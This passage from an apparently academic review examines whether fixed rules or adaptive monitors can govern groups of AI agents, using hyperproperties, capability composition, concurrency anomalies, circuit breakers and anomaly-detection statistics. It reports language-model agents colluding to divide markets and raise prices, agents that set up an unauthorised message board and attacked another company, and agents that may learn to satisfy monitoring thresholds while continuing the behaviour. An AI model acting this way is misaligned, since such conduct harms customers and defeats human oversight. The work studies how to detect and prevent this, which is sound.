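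Their main example is noninterference, a policy under which the commands of users with high clearance must not affect what users with low clearance observe. Imagine that one agent handles confidential redundancy plans while another answers staff questions about meeting rooms. An employee asks for a room on Thursday, and the second agent replies that none is free. Whether this reply leaks anything depends on what the agent would have said if no redundancies had been planned. The trace doesn't contain that answer, so an analyst has to compare at least two traces with the same public question and different secrets.

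This kind of leak doesn't require a malicious agent. Schroeder de Witt and co-authors describe systems in which an agent with access to sensitive data writes a summary or plan for a less privileged agent. The second agent may be able to use it to work out information it has no permission to read, even though nobody shared the original data. An access rule that checks who opened which file won't detect this leak.

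Requirements about averages and accumulation can also span several executions. A limit on the mean response time within each execution is a trace property, but a limit on the mean over all executions is not, because a slow execution may be acceptable if the others are quick enough. Clarkson and Schneider also consider a system that splits a secret into k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. An execution that reveals one share is harmless by itself, but k executions may together reveal the whole secret. A monitor that resets with each execution can't prevent this.

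Fixed tests can still check some of these requirements. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement k-safety if at most k traces are enough to demonstrate any violation and no later events can undo it. They prove that checking such a requirement is equivalent to checking an ordinary safety property on k copies of the system running side by side. In the meeting-room case, a tester could run two copies with different secrets and check that their public answers match. Language models may answer the same question differently each time, so a practical test would probably have to compare many answers statistically. Clarkson and Schneider did not find a complete method for every hyperproperty that forbids a bad outcome. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, surveys the specification languages and algorithms that researchers have since developed, including some for monitoring.

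Restricting a system can also make it violate a hyperproperty. This can't happen with a safety property, because removing possible executions can't add a bad one. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. If someone then removes the options of outputting a fixed 0 or 1, the system always outputs the secret, so it now leaks the secret even though everything it does was allowed before. Someone who narrows what agents may do could in principle create a leak in the same way.

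Adaptive monitoring doesn't remove this limit. A monitor that compares today's run with last month's has more traces, but it has no record of how an agent would have answered with a different secret unless somebody runs that case.

### Proofs about combined capabilities

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) applies these older ideas to AI agents, using a formal model of what agents can do rather than what they have done. A capability might be reading payroll records or posting to a public website. Some capabilities become available only when several others are present together. To find everything a team can do, called its closure, one starts with its members' capabilities, adds whatever these make possible, and repeats until nothing new appears. A team is safe if its closure contains none of the capabilities listed as forbidden.

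Spera's central theorem is that two safe sets of capabilities can have an unsafe union. The proof is a counterexample with three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, in which f is forbidden and becomes available only when u₁ and u₂ are both present. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ can't reach f, but the two together can. This could not happen if each capability depended on only one other, because one of the agents could already reach anything the pair could. Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers already knew of such failures, but claims that treating them formally for AI agents is new.

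Spera checked 900 records of multi-step tool use from two public benchmarks for joint dependencies. An automated rule identified at least one in 42.6 per cent of the records (47.4 per cent in one benchmark and 36.5 per cent in the other). This suggests that the structure behind the theorem is common, but it doesn't show that dangerous combinations are, because a booking tool that needs both a price and a visa check counts the same as a combination that exposes private data. Spera's own team processed both datasets, and a replication on two others was still pending.

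Spera concludes that an architecture that only checks components individually has no formal guarantee of safety, however well the components are designed. This is true if each check tests only whether an agent is safe alone. But Spera also proves that every subset of a safe set is safe, so a stricter local check is possible. A designer can choose one safe set of capabilities for the whole system and give each agent capabilities only from that set. Any team of these agents will be safe, because their combined capabilities stay within the set. The drawback is that if any agent may read the payroll, no agent in the system may post publicly. The cap of 500 units per purchasing agent involves the same trade-off.

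A fixed rule about the group can be less restrictive. Spera shows that a team is unsafe exactly when its combined capabilities include a minimal unsafe set, an unsafe combination that removing any one capability would make safe. A defender could list these sets before deployment and check each new team against the list.

Spera also claims that deciding whether a given combination is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would make a fast general method very unlikely. This appears to be a mistake, because Spera's own algorithm computes closures quickly, and we can settle the question by running it on the whole combination and then again with each member left out in turn. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets is harder, because there may be extremely many of them. If a forbidden capability has ten prerequisites and either of two capabilities can supply each one, there are at least 1,024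 minimal combinations. But a defender who wants to check a particular team doesn't need the list and can compute the closure of the team's combined capabilities.

The larger problem is knowing what to put into the model, which needs a complete account of which capabilities lead to which others and a list of what to forbid. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), a follow-up that translates the model into a logical query language, points out that Spera's method must recompute its map of safely obtainable capabilities from scratch after every change.

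The model also assumes that a capability, once obtained, never goes away. It therefore can't properly represent the report example, where redaction works by removing something and the leak depends on when that happens. The model doesn't account for quantities either. Forty agents that can place orders have the same combined capabilities as one such agent, so the model can't represent the purchasing problem.

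### Proofs about timing

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) examines timing in agents that read from a shared memory, spend time generating a plan, and then write a result or use a tool. Databases have long had to handle several programs changing the same data, but a language model may take seconds or even minutes to generate its output, and the data can change in the meantime.

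In Khan's example, a flight-booking agent reads a travel date of 14 June and starts preparing the reservation. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books the flight for the 14th. No component has failed, but the booking is for the wrong date.

Khan calls this stale generation and formally defines three other anomalies. An agent may rely on a tool that has since disappeared, it may build on another agent's output that is later withdrawn, or its tool calls may take effect in the wrong order. Khan wrote detectors for all four and used a proof checker to verify that they flag every instance that fits the definitions and nothing else. The travel example is invented, and Khan regards finding such failures in production records as an open research question. However, Khan did reproduce a simpler fault, in which one update silently overwrites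 another, in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance.

The remedies are fixed rules about shared data. A system can lock the data while an agent works on it, or it can check whether anything the agent read has changed before the agent writes and, if so, make the agent start again. In Khan's tests, checking used about 8 per cent more tokens on one type of task, while locking multiplied the cost by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another rule dealt with withdrawn outputs. In 120 sessions in which a supervising agent withdrew a plan, the rule prevented the anomaly every time, whereas the anomaly occurred in every session without protection.

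These results weaken the case against static rules, because here the rules prevent harm that arises from interaction between agents, even though they use no information learned about those agents. However, the proofs assume that an agent always produces the same output from the same input, which isn't true of language models in ordinary use. Khan accepts that a flagged event therefore doesn't prove that the old value caused the outcome, since the agent might have written the same thing after reading the new value.

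Data can also be consistent without being secure. In the report example, an agent that publishes the file before the redaction is using the current version, so a check for stale data would not prevent the leak.

### Fixed rules about the group

The argument from views works against any set of local rules that must allow all acceptable work, whether or not those rules are fixed. Suppose a defender replaces them with adaptive monitors, each of which learns one agent's habits from that agent's record. If the harmless and harmful traces look the same from every agent's position, these monitors can't tell them apart either. Detection here depends on how much of the group the defender observes, because learning can't make up for information that never reaches the monitor.

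A fixed rule that covers the whole trace can succeed where local rules fail, as the monitor for the report does, but only if somebody knows what to forbid and the monitor receives enough information to recognise it in time to act. The report example easily meets both conditions, because the danger of publishing unredacted data is obvious and one company probably runs both agents. Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek agents are a harder case, since nobody would have written a rule against box-riding before seeing it. A hard limit can sometimes contain harm that nobody has imagined, but a rule against a specific pattern can't, and even a good one may stop working as the agents change.

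The agents' combined orders are difficult to observe when the agents belong to different owners. If the forty purchasing agents work for forty competing firms, no firm knows the total, and the firms may be unwilling to share their orders. The supplier knows the total and can refuse the excess. But if the agents spread their orders over several suppliers who all depend on one manufacturer, each supplier may find its own orders acceptable while the total exceeds what the manufacturer can deliver. A rule that covered the whole group when there was one supplier then covers only that supplier's share of the orders.

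## What happens when the agents adapt and the rules do not?

Even when a fixed rule covers the whole group, people may call it a failure for any of three reasons. The rule may be incomplete, so that it never covered the harmful case, and a designer can extend it. It may be out of date because the agents' behaviour has changed since it was written, and a designer can revise it. Or it may be unenforced, so that agents can ignore it without penalty, and a designer can add compliance checks. Out-of-date rules are the best argument for monitors that keep revising their criteria, while unenforced rules give little reason to use them.

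### How a rule changes the behaviour it was based on

Designers usually base a rule on records of how agents behaved before the rule existed. Suppose forty agents share a server that can handle 200 requests a minute. Each normally sends about 60 requests an hour at irregular times, so the group sends about 40 a minute. The operator lets each agent send up to 100 requests an hour and resets the count on the hour. During a busy spell, the agents use up their allowances and hold back the rest of their work until the reset. If each then sends 20 requests in the first minute, 800 arrive at once, four times what the server can handle, even though no agent has exceeded its limit.

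The operator's records showed irregular timing because the agents had no reason to pay attention to the time until the limit took effect. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle in economics that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody relies on it to control behaviour. A better fixed rule would probably be enough here. If the operator counted each agent's requests over the previous sixty minutes, the allowances would no longer all renew at the same moment.

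### Traffic laws for robots

Long before language models, computer scientists studied how much a designer can settle in advance. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) considered mobile robots that share a space but have different programmers. If the robots negotiated whenever their paths crossed, they might do little else. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore proposed social laws, restrictions that designers choose before the system runs and that every robot obeys. A simple example is keeping to the right of a path.

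In their case study, robots move between neighbouring cells of a square grid, receive new destinations at random times and must never occupy the same cell. If they can't sense each other, one law that prevents collisions requires them all to follow a single closed route through every cell, in the same direction and without stopping. But on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, a robot would then need 9,999 steps to reach the cell directly behind it.

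A better law is possible if robots can sense others one cell away. It lays one-way streets over the grid, gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrived first, and prescribes how robots move inside the blocks between the streets. On a grid n cells wide, a trip that would take t steps without other robots then takes at most t + 2n steps, plus a term that becomes negligible compared with n as the grid grows. A trip of n steps therefore takes up to about three times as long. This bound assumes that the number of robots grows no faster than the square root of n.

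This result is encouraging for static rules. The law prevents collisions on every trip, even though the designer knows none of the trips in advance. A rule doesn't have to list every situation if it covers the whole class they belong to.

Finding such a law for any given system is harder. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's general model, an agent has a finite number of states, and a law forbids certain actions in certain states. The designer also names focal states, which an agent may need to reach or leave. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a legal plan that is certain to take it to any other, whatever the other agents do within the law. Stricter laws make the other agents more predictable but leave each agent fewer actions to plan with.

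Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law is NP-complete. A designer can check a proposed law fairly quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. This difficulty is less serious than it sounds because the designer has to solve the problem only once and some systems are much easier than the general case. For example, a fast method exists if an agent's state consists of a few separate components and each component's changes depend on only a few laws.

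For security, the model's assumptions matter more than its complexity. Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that every agent obeys the law and that the designer knows the agents' design, which is fixed. They acknowledge both assumptions and ask how vulnerable such a society would be to rogue agents. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that if agents have different designers, it may be irrational for some of them to obey. Morales and Wooldridge (2017) responded to this kind of problem with an evolutionary method for finding rules that agents have good reason to follow. They tested it on simulated traffic. The robots' traffic law is thus complete for the robots in the model, but it could go out of date if someone introduced a different kind of robot, and nothing in the model enforces it.

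### Rules learned at a road junction

*Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2013) describes a program, IRON, that wrote rules while the agents were running. IRON monitored a simulated junction of two roads on a grid of 19 by 19 cells. Three cars entered at every time step, and each followed a random route at one cell per step unless it stopped. Traffic was dense, with cars in more than 40 per cent of the cells. Each car could see only three cells, one to its left, one in front and one to its right.

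IRON started without any rules and went through the same cycle at every tick:

1. It compared the junction with the previous tick and looked for collisions.
2. After a collision, it created a rule that obliged cars to stop in the situation that had come just before.
3. It updated two scores for each rule that had applied. Effectiveness depended on how often cars that followed the rule avoided a collision, and necessity on how often cars that broke it had one.
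4. It dropped rules with persistently low scores and merged groups of specific rules with high scores into more general ones.
5. It sent the current rules to the cars, which followed or broke them at random with a fixed probability.

Both scores are running averages. The new effectiveness score is (1 − α) times the old one plus α times r, where α determines how fast old evidence loses weight and r is the weighted share of successes at the latest tick. Morales and colleagues gave a collision five times the weight of a success. If cars followed a rule twenty times and collided on one of them, r would be 19/(19 + 5), or about 0.79, compared with 0.95 under equal weights.

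In one typical run, cars broke the rules 30 per cent of the time. The first collision came at tick 13 and produced the first rule. At tick 41, IRON merged some of its nine rules, leaving eight. It created its last rule at tick 3,215, and a final merger at tick 3,349 reduced the set to four, which stayed the same for the next 10,000 ticks. One of these rules required cars to give way to a car coming from the left. Another required a car to keep its distance by stopping if the car in front was heading the same way. Cars that broke this rule seldom collided, so its necessity score was only 0.33, but it was needed to rule out collisions completely.

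The four rules prevented all collisions as long as the cars obeyed them. A trip took 27 ticks on average under the rules, compared with 46 with traffic lights and 19 on an empty road. IRON settled on a stable set of rules in all 100 simulations at each rate of rule-breaking up to 50 per cent, but could not find one above 80 per cent.

Designers also can't consider every possible set of rules by hand. Each of the three cells can contain a car with one of four headings, contain nothing, or be irrelevant to the rule. That gives 6³ = 216 possible rules about when to stop, and 2²¹⁶ (more than 10⁶⁵) possible sets of them. IRON explored only 16 rules in the typical run because it responded to collisions that had happened. In the later *On-line Automated Synthesis of Compact Normative Systems*, Morales, López-Sánchez and colleagues add that even a designer with unlimited computing power can't work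 out the rules off-line if the system's possible states are unknown or may change.

IRON tried to fix incomplete rules by filling the gap that each collision exposed. But the researchers had to define a collision in advance, and IRON could detect each gap only after an accident. Waiting for an accident is acceptable in a simulation, but less so if the accident is a leak of medical records. Schroeder de Witt and co-authors want defenders of multi-agent systems to anticipate threats instead of patching systems after they fail, which is nearly the opposite of IRON's method.

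The cars were also easier to govern than real agents might be, because they broke rules at random and never learned to exploit one. Morales and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and note that rules in their model carry no sanctions. In his thesis, Morales describes later versions of the method, including one designed to leave agents as much freedom as possible and another that lets the operator decide how much evidence a new rule requires. Requiring less evidence allows the program to respond sooner but makes it more likely to forbid something harmless.

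### Circuit breakers in financial markets

Financial markets are the longest record of fixed rules applied to agents that adapt, because traders study the rules and change their behaviour to suit them. Many traders now use programs to trade. One fixed rule is the circuit breaker, which halts trading after prices move by a preset amount. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, describe it as regulators' standard tool against downward price spirals, but say it is still poorly understood.

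The US stock market suffered a spiral of this kind, now known as the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. Prices plunged within minutes, leaving the Dow Jones index nearly 1,000 points below the previous day's close, and then recovered most of the sudden loss almost as fast. A joint report by the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced the crash partly to a program that a large investor was using to sell futures contracts on a share index. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High volume normally means that many buyers are available. That afternoon, much of it came from high-speed trading programs passing the same contracts among themselves, so the selling program sped up just as genuine buyers became scarce. Others have disputed how much this one sale mattered.

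According to the regulators, the selling rule was incomplete because it did not take price into account. It also relied on a link between volume and demand that disappeared when the other programs changed their behaviour. The market-wide circuit breaker was also incomplete, because it responded only to a fall of at least 10 per cent in the index. The index fell by less than that, although some individual shares briefly traded for a cent. But another fixed rule seems to have helped end the crash. The futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Regulators later introduced pauses for individual shares and lowered the market-wide thresholds.

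China had a much worse experience with the market-wide circuit breaker it introduced in January 2016. A fall of 5 per cent in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 per cent ended it for the day. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January, when trading ended within half an hour of the opening. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker from 8 January, after four trading days in use. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, by Wang, Kim and colleagues, examines the two days on which it halted the market.

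*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) offers an explanation based on a mathematical model of investors who trade to share risk. Investors know they won't be able to sell during a halt, so as the price approaches the threshold, those who don't want to be stuck with their shares have a reason to sell immediately. Their sales push the price closer to the threshold, which makes a halt more likely and gives more investors a reason to sell. In the model, a circuit breaker tends to lower prices and make them more volatile, which increases the chance that the market will reach the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. The published version (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) also predicts a surge of trading near the threshold and reports that its empirical analysis supports the model's predictions.

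If this explanation is right, the Chinese rule failed because introducing a circuit breaker changed how traders responded to a 5 per cent fall. In that sense, the rule was out of date on the day it came into force, even though it covered steep falls and the exchanges applied it exactly. But two days of trading are not much evidence, and the market might have fallen by 7 per cent anyway. Critics in China also argued that the 5 per cent threshold was too easy to reach and that the 7 per cent threshold was too close to it.

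In the United States, a similar rule did better in March 2020, when share prices collapsed because of the coronavirus pandemic. The S&P 500 index fell by 7 per cent on four days, and each time trading stopped for 15 minutes. The index did not reach the next threshold, 13 per cent, on any of those days. A working group of US exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market. However, the exchanges were judging a rule they operated themselves, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the halts.

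Hui Chen, who co-wrote *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, questioned in an MIT Sloan article whether the American market had needed so many pauses during a major shock to economic fundamentals. Prices sometimes fall because companies have become less valuable, he argued, and a halt then only delays the adjustment. In the paper's model, however, circuit breakers can make investors either better or worse off overall.

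The gap between the first two thresholds was six percentage points in the United States and two in China. This may help explain the different results, but the two markets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes triggering a halt based on how volatile the price is instead of how far it has fallen, which reduces the magnet effect in the paper's model. When a rule encourages the behaviour it is meant to prevent, a better trigger may therefore help more than continual revision.

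### Fines for language-model agents

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested the effect of enforcement on language-model agents. They used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the total quantity determines the price. Two firms, each run by one agent, could make two products in every round. Each product cost one firm $40 per unit to make and the other $50, and each firm could make up to 100 units in total. The researchers told the agents to maximise their firms' long-run profits. The agents couldn't exchange messages, but they saw the results of up to 30 earlier rounds and kept notes on their plans.

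The experiment follows an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, in which language-model firms divided such a market between them without being told to. Each product's price is $100 minus 50 cents for every unit the two firms make of it. The benchmark for competition is the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, in which neither firm can increase its profit by changing only its own quantities. At that equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of the product that is cheaper for it to make and 27 of the other, and both products sell for about $63. If the firms instead divide the market, and each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, prices rise to $70 and each firm's profit increases from about $1,444 to $1,800 per round, at the customers' expense.

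Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three sets of conditions:

- No governance. The agents received only the market information and their instructions.
- A prohibition in the prompt. This text banned collusion, market division and artificial limits on output, and warned that decisions might be monitored. Nothing happened to agents that ignored it.
- Detection and sanctions. A conventional program looked for signs of coordination in the published quantities, such as simultaneous changes, high concentration and specialisation. Firms that crossed its thresholds first received a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit (at least $200), and as a last resort a temporary suspension. In every round, each agent saw both firms' status and advice on how to regain good standing.

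A firm has no financial reason to collude when pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the probability that collusion leads to a sanction, S is the expected loss from that sanction and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion. In the example, Δπ is about $356 per round, so if a firm has an even chance of being sanctioned, the expected loss from the sanction must be at least $711 for each round of collusion. The sanctions can work even if the agents don't accept the rule as right, as long as they respond to the cost.

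The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with itself and with each of the others. They ran each of the six pairings 15 times under each condition, for 90 runs per condition. They graded collusion from tier 0 (no evidence) to tier 4 (severe) by how far specialisation and concentration exceeded the equilibrium level.

| | No governance | Prohibition in the prompt | Detection and sanctions |
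|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, was 1.28 for sanctions against no governance and 1.21 for sanctions against the prohibition. An effect of 0.8 is conventionally considered large. Runs of the same pairing are not fully independent, so the researchers also treated the six pairings as the units of comparison. The mean tier was lower with sanctions in all six, which gives a p-value of 0.031, the lowest their test can produce with six pairings. The prohibition had mixed effects. It lowered the mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast paired with itself, but GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

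This is the clearest case of a rule that is stated but not enforced. The prohibition explicitly named market division, so it was not incomplete in that respect, but the agents mostly divided the market anyway. It was somewhat ambiguous, because the same text included an instruction to choose quantities that would maximise their own firm's profit, and an obvious way to do that is to concentrate on the cheaper product. The threat of sanctions was also rarely enough by itself. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

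The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the fines, because agents under sanctions also received regular feedback and explicit advice to diversify, and no group received the notices without the fines. The researchers had also tuned the sanctions in pilot runs, and a prohibition written with as much care might have worked better.

A more serious problem is that the researchers graded collusion with the same two measures that the program penalised, specialisation and concentration. Agents that followed the advice to diversify would improve their grade whether or not customers benefited. Lin and colleagues' agents, for instance, often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If the two firms do this with opposite products, the total is 85 units of each and the price is $57.50, lower than in the competitive equilibrium. The grading system would still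 classify this as severe collusion because each firm is highly specialised.

*Institutional AI* reports a very large "profit excess" for ungoverned firms, but this seems to compare their profit over a whole run with the equilibrium profit for a single round. The two firms' average total of 79,829 equals about 27.6 rounds of their combined equilibrium profit, so in any longer run they would have earned less than competing firms in equilibrium. The study is therefore good evidence that sanctions changed the pattern of production, but weak evidence that they protected customers from high prices.

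The experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also does not compare fixed rules with adaptive monitoring. The program's thresholds stayed the same throughout the main experiment, so the successful method was itself a static rule set, which applied to the group and carried consequences. The researchers warn that agents may learn to satisfy such thresholds without giving up the behaviour the thresholds are meant to detect. Their agents had little opportunity to do so, because they could learn only from the notes and results of the current run. A test of whether the thresholds would become outdated would need to let agents carry their experience from one run to the next and measure prices as well as specialisation.

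## How could a monitor tell harmful emergence from useful emergence?

The program in the Cournot experiment fined firms for specialising, whether or not their customers paid more. Anomaly detectors similarly flag behaviour for being new, even when it is harmless. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), the computer scientists Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why network operators seldom used anomaly detection despite the large amount of research on it. Part of their answer was that unusual activity isn't necessarily malicious. A detector can flag traffic that doesn't resemble the traffic it learned from, but a person still has to work out what the difference means for that network. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap. It is probably wider for groups of AI agents, because their operators often welcome new ways of working.

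### Twenty harmful events in a million

Suppose a group of agents has 1,000,000 interactions a day. Of these, 5,000 are new and useful, 20 are new and harmful, and the rest are familiar and harmless. A perfect novelty detector flags exactly the 5,020 new interactions. Only 20 of them are harmful, so its precision for detecting harm is 0.4 per cent. More training can't improve this figure, because the detector already identifies new interactions without error.

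A detector that looks for harm directly can still produce mostly false alarms. One that catches 99 per cent of harmful interactions and has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would catch about 20 harmful interactions but raise about 10,000 false alarms. Its precision would be about 0.2 per cent, half that of the novelty detector. If a person needed five minutes to check each alarm, checking one day's alarms would take more than 800 hours.

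Axelsson explained this problem in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). By Bayes' theorem,

precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate (the share of all events that are harmful), d is the share of harmful events that the detector catches, and f is the false-positive rate. When b is tiny, f largely determines the result. People who ignore b and judge a detector by its accuracy alone commit the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions, so his base rate is the same as the one here.

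| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Precision if the detector catches 99% of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 17% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 66% |

Catching more of the harm improves precision much less than lowering the false-positive rate does. At a false-positive rate of 0.001 per cent, 58 per cent of a detector's alarms are correct even if it catches only 70 per cent of the harm. Axelsson doubted that people would tolerate even this many false alarms. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested to him that most people stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time, although nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security.

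These figures depend on what counts as one event. Suppose the million interactions belong to 1,000 joint tasks, and the 20 harmful ones all fall within two of them. If the monitor judges whole tasks, the base rate rises from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500. With the same detection and false-positive rates as before, the monitor raises about ten false alarms a day and its precision is about 17 per cent. This is a statistical reason to monitor the group rather than each message, in addition to the reasons based on what a single agent's record leaves out. However, a monitor that waits for a whole task to unfold may respond too late, and it may judge tasks less accurately than single interactions.

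### Reacting to damage

Some researchers have looked to the human immune system for another way to narrow the gap. Early security software modelled on it followed the textbook idea that the body attacks whatever is foreign to it. A program generated random detectors, discarded those that matched normal network connections, and used the rest to watch for abnormal ones. Aickelin and Cayzer (2002), in *The Danger Theory and Its Application to Artificial Immune Systems*, pointed out that covering everything abnormal becomes impractical as networks grow, especially since normal behaviour keeps changing.

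Aickelin and Cayzer suggested borrowing from the immunologist Polly Matzinger, who argued that the immune system responds to danger rather than foreignness. The body tolerates foreign things such as food and gut bacteria, and it sometimes attacks its own cells when they are under stress. In her danger theory, cells that die unnaturally send out alarm signals, and the immune system reacts to whatever it finds near them. Immunologists disputed the theory, but Aickelin and Cayzer cared only about whether it would make better software. The danger signals they proposed for a computer included abnormal memory use, inappropriate disk activity, unexpectedly frequent changes to files, and programs that stop abnormally.

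In the theory, an immune cell becomes active only if it both recognises something and receives a danger signal. The same rule could help a monitor of AI agents. If the harm detector from the example examines only the 5,020 new interactions, it raises about 50 false alarms instead of 10,000, and its precision rises to 28 per cent. This assumes that all harm is new and that the detector is as accurate about unfamiliar behaviour as about familiar behaviour. The second assumption is especially doubtful. If the detector wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the useful new interactions, it would raise 500 false alarms and its precision would be about 4 per cent.

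*Danger Theory* (Aickelin, Bentley and colleagues, 2003) proposed an intrusion detector that would link alerts about actual damage with alerts about actions that could be either legitimate or preparation for an attack. The second kind of alert would matter much more if damage occurred nearby in time, space or network structure. The paper was a research plan and had no results. *Designing an Artificial Immune System inspired Intrusion Detection System* (2022) still recommended danger theory to designers.

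The difficulty is defining danger. *Artificial Immune Systems (INTROS 2)* (2013) compares choosing a danger signal to choosing the fitness function in an evolutionary algorithm, the score that determines which candidate solutions survive. Several of Aickelin and Cayzer's candidate danger signals also still depend on novelty. Memory use is "too high" only relative to some normal level, and one signal on their list is the presence of something foreign.

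A good danger signal must also appear while the damage is still small. Unfilled orders would be a fairly good signal for the forty purchasing agents, because they show up quickly and measure the problem directly. But in the example of the two agents that share a folder, publishing customers' names doesn't crash a program or use an unusual amount of memory. The first sign of damage might be a customer's complaint, long after it was too late to withdraw the names.

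### Four tests

A monitor could use at least four tests to decide whether a new group behaviour is harmful. The tests require different information and produce different errors.

| Test | What it needs | Where it misjudges |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from the baseline | A record of earlier behaviour | Flags useful novelty, and passes harm that was already common when the record began |
| Breach of an authorisation | A statement of what the agents may do | Passes harm that consists of permitted acts, and flags useful acts that nobody thought to permit |
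| Outcome against a benchmark | A measurable outcome and a defensible standard | Misses harm that the measure leaves out, and may give its result too late |
| Rerun without interaction | A copy of the system that people can reset and run many times | Shows what the interaction caused, but not whether it was good |

The authorisation test handles the Hugging Face incident easily, because nobody had given the agents permission to set up a message board or attack another company. An observer could condemn both without a theory of emergence. The other tests might have done worse. Agents had been using an earlier board since May, so a baseline from June could have included such boards as normal. If the benchmark had been the agents' evaluation scores, a successful attack might have looked like progress.

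A rerun without interaction might have shown that the group achieved more than its members could have alone. But the same is probably true of the agents that found software vulnerabilities for Anthropic, whose teamwork was welcome, so this result wouldn't distinguish harmful emergence from useful emergence. It is also hard to remove only the interaction. In Anthropic's experiment, the coordinated agents were also free to choose where to search, so interaction wasn't the only difference. Reruns also can't detect harm that arises because agents with the same model act alike without influencing each other. And since language models vary their output, a single rerun proves little.

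### Pricing agents

Prices are a harder case for authorisation, because every seller is allowed to set its own. Current US law prohibits sellers from explicitly agreeing to keep prices high, but generally allows them to reach the same prices just by watching each other. A legislator could ban pricing algorithms altogether, as San Francisco has done for rents. That rule is clear, but it also blocks algorithms that would have made the market more competitive.

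In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two language-model agents set prices for two competing firms. In each of 300 periods, both agents chose a price and then saw both prices and their own firm's sales and profit. Each agent also had the results of the last 100 periods and its own notes. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit, but not how demand worked or that the rival was a computer program. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

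Demand followed a standard formula in which buyers mostly, but not always, prefer the cheaper product. If each unit costs 1 to make, firm 1 sells

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

units at price p₁ when its rival charges p₂, and the 1 in the denominator represents people who buy from neither firm. From this formula, we can work out two benchmarks. One is the Nash equilibrium of a single period, this time in prices instead of quantities. The other is the price that a monopolist would charge if it owned both firms. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they paid.

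| | Price | Units sold per firm | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1.47 | 47 | 22.3 | 71.5 |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 36 | 33.7 | 32.7 |

The main experiment used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and compared two prompts in 21 runs each. One prompt stressed profit, and the other mentioned that a firm usually sells more if it charges less than its competitor. Both led to prices above the Nash level, but the prompt that stressed profit led to higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level. In the latest version of their paper (August 2026), Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold for the much newer GPT-5.2.

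A monitor that flags departures from a baseline could flag the wrong behaviour in this market. The agents reached high prices quickly, so a monitor that learned its baseline afterwards would treat those prices as normal and flag a new seller who charged less. Fish and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing prices with a benchmark, but they could calculate it only because they had written the demand formula. A regulator of a real market would have to estimate the benchmark.

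Their method also comes close to a rerun test, since they could return a simulation to any point and change something. They made 3,024 such interventions, replacing one agent's plan with each of three sentences about avoiding a price war, for both agents in all 42 runs and at each of periods 2 to 13. The agents then set substantially higher prices than they had without the implanted sentence, which is good evidence that worries about price wars were part of the cause.

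This finding suggests a weakness in reruns without interaction. Suppose a researcher replaced the live rival with a recording of its prices that couldn't respond to the agent. An agent that didn't know about the replacement might keep its price high because it still expected a price cut to start a price war. The rerun would then suggest that interaction had nothing to do with the high price, even though the agent was acting on its beliefs about interaction.

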